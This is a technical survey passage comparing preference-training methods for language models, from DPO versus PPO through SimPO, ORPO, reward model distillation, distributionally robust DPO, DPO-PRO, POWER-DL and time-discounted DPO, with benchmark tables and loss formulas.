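In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets separately. They averaged each model's scores over six areas: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the starting model.

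Much of the 9.5-point range across datasets comes from safety scores, and without them it shrinks to about 5.5 points. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

The researchers then trained the model on five of the datasets with both DPO and PPO. They cut the larger datasets to the same size and trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
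|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The best and worst datasets differed by 6.3 points with either method. Two datasets picked at random from the five differ by an average of 2.9 points with DPO, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 0.7. By this measure, changing the dataset had about four times the effect of changing the algorithm.

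Changing the algorithm affected individual skills more than the overall average. PPO raised the coding score by an average of 2.9 points and lowered the truthfulness score by 2.5, and these changes largely cancel in the overall average. A developer who cares mostly about code might reasonably give the choice of algorithm more weight than they would based on the overall average alone.

The number of pairs mattered less than their source. Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered DPO's average by 1.1 points, and cutting Nectar from about 180,000 pairs to the same number lowered it by 0.8. DPO's average was lower with either full dataset than with UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs.

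Ivison and colleagues conclude that careful preference labels matter more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. For example, averaging UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness gave 61.0, while using its single overall rating gave 60.3. This conclusion can be consistent with the finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most, because a careful labeller picks better responses from the same pool.

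### DPO, SimPO and ORPO after equal tuning

SimPO and ORPO are much closer to DPO than PPO is. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how much of the reported difference between such closely related methods comes from how researchers train and tune them. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with ORPO's original loss, the model reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. When they instead fine-tuned the model in a separate stage and then trained it with only the log-odds term, it reached 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

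The extra stage alone was not enough. When the researchers kept ORPO's fine-tuning term after it, the win rate was only 13.4%. That term may therefore explain much of DPO's lead over ORPO in the experiments by Meng and colleagues, which also started from a fine-tuned Llama model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues then gave every method a fine-tuning stage and its own search over learning rates and $\beta$. The table shows the best result for each of the three methods.

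| Task and starting model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama-3.2-3B (win rate) | 35.6 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B (win rate) | 2.6 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| Six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B (% correct) | 22.2 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| Six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-14B (% correct) | 24.0 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 32.8 |

The differences on summaries are well within the sampling error of 500 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, each score has an interval of about ±2 points, so SimPO's lead over DPO is uncertain too. On mathematics, SimPO comes last of the three at both model sizes. The gap is about 1.3 points, and the standard deviations across four seeds are at most 0.7. At 14 billion parameters, one test, Minerva, accounts for most of the gap.

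A larger difference remained between two families of methods. DPO, SimPO and ORPO compare the two responses in a pair. Others, such as NCA and ASFT, raise the score of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one separately. On Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter model, the four methods that compare responses scored 19.0 to 21.5%, and the four others scored 13.5 to 17.3%. If the family made no difference, the chance that all four comparing methods would outscore all four others would be one in 70. The researchers suggest that the separate losses partly train the model to move all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which does not help to order the responses. With the smallest model, the two families did about equally well.

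The researchers also varied the amount of fine-tuning data used before preference training, from 1% to 100% of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations. With 5 to 10% of the data, the methods reached at least 95% of the performance they achieved with all of it. With less than 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods. At 3%, even ASFT overtook SimPO and ORPO. The researchers reused the settings they had tuned with the full dataset, so some methods might have recovered with new tuning. The number of preference pairs stayed the same, so these results do not show which method works best with a small preference dataset.

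### Whether a ranking of methods carries over to another dataset

A large difference between methods often persists when the preference dataset changes. The methods that compare responses beat the others on UltraFeedback with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and again on mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. PPO beat DPO on all five datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried, even though the average difference was small.

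Even so, DPO could score higher than PPO on a sixth dataset. PPO's advantage over DPO averages 0.68 points across the five datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.51. If the differences on other datasets follow a normal distribution, DPO has about a one in seven chance of scoring higher on a new one. This estimate applies only to datasets similar to the five, and to the overall average rather than to a particular skill.

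The evidence for a stable ranking is weaker for DPO, SimPO and ORPO. Of the three, SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score after training on UltraFeedback but the lowest score on mathematics. The starting model and the kind of test changed along with the dataset, so it is impossible to say which caused the reversal. Gorbatovski and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama on both summaries and UltraFeedback, but the methods' results were too close on both tasks to rank them.

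The best settings also changed with the data. For that Llama model, the best $\beta$ on summaries and UltraFeedback respectively was 0.05 and 0.01 for DPO, 0.5 and 1 for SimPO, and 0.5 and 0.2 for ORPO. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the best values were 0.1 for DPO, 20 for SimPO and 0.001 for ORPO. Reusing the settings from another dataset could therefore distort a comparison.

The ranking of datasets seems somewhat steadier than the ranking of these methods. The five datasets in the comparison of DPO and PPO ranked in the same order with both algorithms, and TuluDPO ranked first in its group for eight different models. Datasets with similar scores, such as UltraFeedback and ORPO-DPO-mix, still changed places between models. A lead of one or two points for DPO, SimPO or ORPO on one dataset is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for another dataset, unless the researcher retunes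 the methods on the new data.

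## Methods for preferences that differ between training and use

A developer can retune a method only on existing data, so if future users will have different preferences that nobody has recorded yet, any protection has to come from the training method. Corrections for randomly flipped preference labels do not address this problem, so researchers instead assume that the new preferences will differ from the recorded ones in some limited way, and train a policy that should still do well within those limits.

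### Fitting the policy to a reward model

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness of DPO. When a dataset contains each pair only once, the margin on each pair can grow without limit, and $\beta$ affects only how quickly it grows.

Their method, reward model distillation, puts an explicit reward model back between the data and the policy. The developer first trains a reward model $r$ on the preference pairs in the usual way. The policy then learns to reproduce the reward model's margins in its own implicit reward:

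$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)+\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

If the reward model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.5, the loss on the pair is zero at an implicit margin of 0.7 and rises to 1.69 at a margin of 2, so the margin has a finite target. This step uses no labels, so the developer can add unlabelled pairs. The reward model can be larger than the policy, and the developer can compute all its scores in advance.

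Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the policy that maximises the reward model's score with the usual KL penalty, provided the policy is unrestricted and the pairs cover every possible response. The policy therefore also learns the reward model's mistakes. Distillation may still help on unfamiliar data, where explicit reward models were a few points more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in experiments by Lin and colleagues.

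### The least favourable reward model

A reward model trained on unrepresentative data may be wrong about what users want. The second version of the method therefore uses a family of reward models, $r_1$ to $r_k$, in the hope that at least one is close to the users' preferences. The goal is the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \min_i \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

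Let $\pi_i$ be the best policy for reward model $r_i$ alone. With that policy, the expression in brackets equals $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_i)$. The least favourable reward model is therefore the one whose best policy lies closest to the reference model, because it offers the least to gain. In practice, the researchers minimise

$$\min_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i) + \omega\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

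For each batch, the first term fits the policy to whichever reward model it already matches best. The second term, with weight $\omega$, penalises the policy for assigning low probability to the reference model's usual responses. This penalty would also discourage the shift to the unseen response C in the earlier counterexample.

The proof linking this loss to the stated goal has a gap. It swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which generally requires the family of reward models to contain every average of its members. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, one reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and another does the reverse. Any change of policy then loses reward under one of them, so the safest policy is the reference model itself. The policy selected by the theorem would instead favour either A or B. With a few separate reward models, the method is better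 described as fitting the nearest plausible reward model while pulling the policy towards the reference model.

### An experiment with a length bias

To test both versions, Fisch and colleagues trained a reference reward on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and relabelled all the pairs with it. The reference reward scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary scored higher from 20% to 80%. Every label still agreed with the reference reward, so the bias came entirely from which pairs were sampled.

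The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model on each set and scored its summaries with the reference reward. For the family version, they trained five reward models on subsamples in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

All the methods improved on the fine-tuned starting model at every level of bias. When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, distillation from one reward model beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and distillation from the family of reward models generally did better still. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from one reward model did best, again significantly better than DPO and IPO. DPO with only the pull towards the reference model added did no better than distillation, so the finite targets seem to matter more than that pull.

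The family of reward models probably helped because the researchers built it around the bias they were testing. On training sets that favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model that had the opposite bias and was closer to the reference reward. A family of checkpoints from a single training run gave no improvement. A developer who does not know which bias to expect would have to guess how to vary the reward models.

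Distillation did not reduce quality on data without an added bias. After training on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the family version won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, the single version 65.6% and DPO 64.2%, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. In direct comparisons with DPO, the single version won and lost equally often (48.2% each). Distillation takes more work than DPO because it requires training and running one or more reward models. Fisch and colleagues did not test SimPO or ORPO.

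### The worst case over data distributions

Distributionally robust DPO needs no family of reward models, because it considers changes in the data directly. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of labelled pairs and $\ell$ the DPO loss on one pair. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of $P_0$:

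$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell].$$

A radius $\rho$ of zero gives ordinary DPO. A larger radius covers bigger shifts, but the policy fits the observed data less well in order to do better on cases that may never occur. If the distance is the KL divergence and the dataset has $n$ pairs, a radius of $\log n$ is large enough for the worst-case distribution to put all its weight on a single pair.

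With the KL divergence, the worst distribution gives each observed pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, so the pairs that the policy fits worst count most. Xu and colleagues call this version KLDPO and set the temperature $\tau$ instead of the radius. A lower temperature corresponds to a larger radius.

Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with high loss, whereas KLDPO gives them more. In the earlier example with 20% of labels swapped, the average push towards the better response rises from 0.13 with plain DPO to 0.22 with Dr. DPO at $\beta'=1$ (using normalised weights), but falls to about zero with KLDPO at $\tau=1$. KLDPO therefore suits data with reliable labels, where a high loss comes from an underrepresented kind of pair rather than a labelling error.

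KLDPO can only reweight the recorded pairs. If a dataset contains a pair once, with A marked better than B, no distribution within a finite KL divergence of that dataset contains the same pair with B marked better. KLDPO therefore accounts for users who would reverse the label only if similar pairs elsewhere in the data already reflect their preferences.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into another, so it also allows for pairs that are not in the dataset. Solving this version exactly is impractical for a language model. Xu and colleagues approximate it with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data:

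$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \rho\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2},$$

where $z$ stands for the data in a pair. The penalty discourages policies whose loss changes sharply when the data change slightly. The approximation is justified for a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the theory covers only small shifts when the dataset is large.

Both versions may also need more data than DPO when no shift occurs. For a simple class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ as the amount of data $n$ grows, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for DPO. These rates are theoretical guarantees, not measured results, and they leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

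### Tests of the two versions

In the clearest test of a preference shift, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on labels from a mixture of two rewards, one for expressing fear and one for expressing anger. The training mixture put most of the weight on fear, and the evaluation gradually moved the weight towards anger. DPO scored best near the training mixture, and its score fell substantially as the weight moved. KLDPO and WDPO had stable scores and outperformed DPO under the shift.

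In a second test, Llama-3.2-1B was trained on equal mixtures of two ArmoRM objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five, including the two used in training, so some of the improvement is unrelated to unfamiliar preferences.

For larger models, the researchers used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst of ten responses per prompt, then tested the models on six benchmarks. The table shows scores, in percent, for four of the benchmarks.

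| Model and method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WDPO | 62 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.005$) | 74 | 19 | 35 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.005$) | 72 | 24 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.01$) | 75 | 22 | 36 | 37 |

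KLDPO does much better than DPO on instruction following and mathematics, but on the 8-billion-parameter model it loses 8 to 10 points on multistep reasoning. These benchmarks measure skills rather than new preferences. Preference training can damage a model's mathematics, so a method may score well here because it changes the model less. Including the starting models in the comparison would help to check this, but they are not included.

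The temperatures are also extremely low. At $\tau=0.005$, a difference of 0.02 in loss gives one pair 55 times the weight of another. Applied as written, the formula may concentrate training on the few worst pairs at each step. Because of limited computing power, Xu and colleagues tested only KLDPO on the largest model, and their main comparisons omit SimPO and ORPO.

### Uncertain labels in a maternal health programme

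Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, consider it too cautious to guard against changes in the prompts and responses as well as the preferences. Their method, DPO-PRO, trusts the text of each pair and allows only the preference probability to change. It needs an estimate $q$ of the share of judgements that favour the first response. The worst case moves this estimate by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ against whichever response the policy currently prefers. With $m$ for the implicit reward margin, the loss on a pair is

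$$q\,\ell(m)+(1-q)\,\ell(-m)+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|,$$

as long as the adjusted probability stays between 0 and 1.

With $\rho=0.1$, an 80% preference could fall to 67% in the worst case, which lowers the best margin from 1.39 to 0.72. A 55% preference could reverse, so its best margin is zero. The method resembles label smoothing, but it smooths close preferences more than clear ones. With ordinary binary labels, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the extra term is zero and the method is the same as plain DPO.

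Kim and colleagues used a reward model to calculate $q$ on UltraFeedback, then mixed in reversed preferences at a rate of 30% or 60%. They trained Phi-3-mini and had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained model's responses with the chosen ones in the dataset.

| Method | Win rate, no reversals | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO ($\rho=0.008$) | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
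| DPO-PRO ($\rho=0.03$) | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO ($\rho=0.1$) | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO scores 0.5 to 3.4 points lower than DPO when no labels are reversed, and it still scores lower when 30% are reversed. It leads only at 60%, where the training data favour the wrong response on average. For example, a 90% preference for A becomes a 42% preference. A method then does better the less it learns from the labels, so this lead is weak evidence of useful robustness.

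The applied case is a mobile health programme for mothers run by the non-profit ARMMAN. Health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week, and a planning algorithm uses a reward function to decide whom to call. A language model writes that function from an instruction, such as a request to favour young mothers with low incomes. Preferences between reward functions are hard to judge because a function's quality depends on the calls that result from it.

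Kim and colleagues used anonymised data to simulate the programme with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. GPT-4o-mini compared 9,500 pairs of reward functions ten times each, and $q$ was the share of its votes for one function in the pair. They scored the resulting call plans with reward functions written by people. Without added noise, DPO scored 5,465 and the four versions of DPO-PRO scored 5,531 to 5,797. With 30% reversals, DPO scored 5,707 and DPO-PRO scored 5,791 to 5,905.

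DPO-PRO leads in both cases, but DPO gained 242 points when the researchers added noise to its labels. They suggest that noise can prevent overfitting and that the original labels were already unreliable. Random variation between runs could also explain part of the gain. When an AI judge compared the call plans, the results were mixed, and two of the four DPO-PRO versions did worse than DPO without added noise. An existing method that uses Gemini 2.0 to repeatedly revise its reward functions scored higher, at 6,073, but it is slower and depends on an outside company's model, which can be a problem with sensitive health data. Kim and colleagues did not test SimPO or ORPO.

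### Responses with too few comparisons

Preference data can also mislead when users' preferences stay the same, if the dataset has too few comparisons of some responses. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two resulting kinds of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response wins a rare comparison by chance and the policy learns to write it. In Type II, a good response loses a rare comparison and the policy stops writing it, even if the starting model was right to favour it. Both can happen without labelling mistakes, because under the Bradley-Terry model the worse response sometimes wins a comparison.

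DPO, IPO and SimPO all suffer from both Type I and Type II failures in constructed examples with three responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy falls short of the best one by more than 0.15 in the Type I example and more than 0.1 in the Type II example. Each failure has a probability of at least about 10%, whatever the size of the dataset. Staying close to the reference model does not prevent either failure.

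Their first remedy, POWER, comes from a worst-case argument over rewards that fit the data. Its practical loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+1}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\lambda\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

POWER is close to SimPO with ORPO's fine-tuning term added. This term prevents the failure in the paper's Type I example, because a response that won once by chance has little influence compared with one that won many times. POWER still fails in the Type II example.

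The second remedy, dynamic labels, deals with Type II by letting each label move towards the policy's current opinion during training. Take a pair whose recorded labels all agree, let $b_t$ be the working label at step $t$, and let $\sigma(d_t)$ be the probability that the policy implies for the chosen response. The label starts at 1 and follows

$$b_{t+1}=(1-k)\,b_t+k\,\sigma(d_t),$$

while the policy moves towards $b_t$ at a speed proportional to how often the pair appears in the data. Whichever moves faster largely determines where they meet. In an invented example, the policy starts at 50% and the equations run until both stop changing. If the label moves ten times as fast as the policy, the policy ends at 51%. If the policy moves ten times as fast as the label, it ends at 84%, and at a hundred times as fast it reaches 97%. The policy therefore learns common comparisons and largely ignores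 rare ones.

Pairs rarely repeat in real datasets, so the method has to rely on similar pairs to make this distinction. Dynamic labels could also suppress a real but rare preference, because the method treats rare preferences as less reliable.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested the combined method, POWER-DL, against DPO, SimPO, ORPO and other methods with Llama-3-8B. Their base experiments use existing responses, and their instruct experiments use responses sampled from the model. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

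| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 / 2.4 | 33.4 / 23.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 33.4 / 23.0 |
| DPO | 18.5 / 10.0 | 40.9 / 29.6 | 22.5 / 13.3 | 44.2 / 38.4 |
| SimPO | 25.4 / 13.7 | 43.2 / 32.6 | 24.4 / 16.4 | 43.2 / 26.8 |
| ORPO | 24.0 / 11.2 | 43.0 / 27.1 | 23.2 / 14.7 | 45.5 / 33.3 |
| POWER | 29.6 / 19.0 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 46.9 / 38.0 |
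| POWER-DL | 31.5 / 21.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 | 27.0 / 17.3 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

POWER-DL leads all three methods on both measures in every setting. Its advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is 13.0 points in the first column and 4.5 to 6.3 in the others. The 13.0-point advantage comes from training on only about 7,000 pairs written by other models, which fits the theory that sparse data cause the problem. Adding dynamic labels to POWER accounts for 2 to 4 points. Another method, χPO, scores slightly higher than POWER-DL on Arena-Hard in the HelpSteer2 instruct setting (35.8%).

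None of these experiments measured how many comparisons each kind of response had, or changed the preferences between training and testing. They show that POWER-DL is a strong general method, but not that it still works well when users' preferences change. They show no loss of quality from its caution, though POWER-DL adds two settings to tune.

The last column ranks DPO, SimPO and ORPO differently from an experiment by Meng and colleagues that used almost the same recipe. Using ArmoRM's labels, they found SimPO ahead of DPO and DPO ahead of ORPO. Here the order on AlpacaEval 2 is reversed, and SimPO trails DPO by almost 12 points on Arena-Hard. The starting model's AlpacaEval 2 score also differs (33.4% here and 26.0% in theirs), so the tuning, the model version or the test conditions could explain the different rankings.

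### Preferences that drift over time

If the dataset records when each label was given, a developer can use the dates to detect and follow a trend in preferences. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the reward behind the labels changes over time and that users will want what the latest labels reflect. Its method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the ordinary loss on a pair from time $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the present and the discount factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to SimPO's margin) lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a pair's weight halves about every 13.5 time steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

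The theory limits the total amount of drift, so preferences may shift gradually or suddenly. To simulate both, Son and colleagues switched between PairRM and ArmoRM as the labeller partway through a dataset, either at once or step by step. They also simulated drift using the opinions of different groups in a survey dataset. They report that non-stationary DPO clearly outperforms ordinary DPO when preferences drift and matches it when they do not.

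Discounting discards information even when preferences have not changed. With 100 time steps of equal size and $\gamma=0.95$, a weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted one from 39 steps. The effect may not show in a large dataset with many near-duplicates, but it could matter in a small one. In their summary of results, Son and colleagues name only ordinary DPO among the methods they compared. Because the discount multiplies the whole loss on a pair, a developer could also apply it to SimPO or ORPO without changing either formula. The developer could choose $\gamma$ by testing on the most recent labels.
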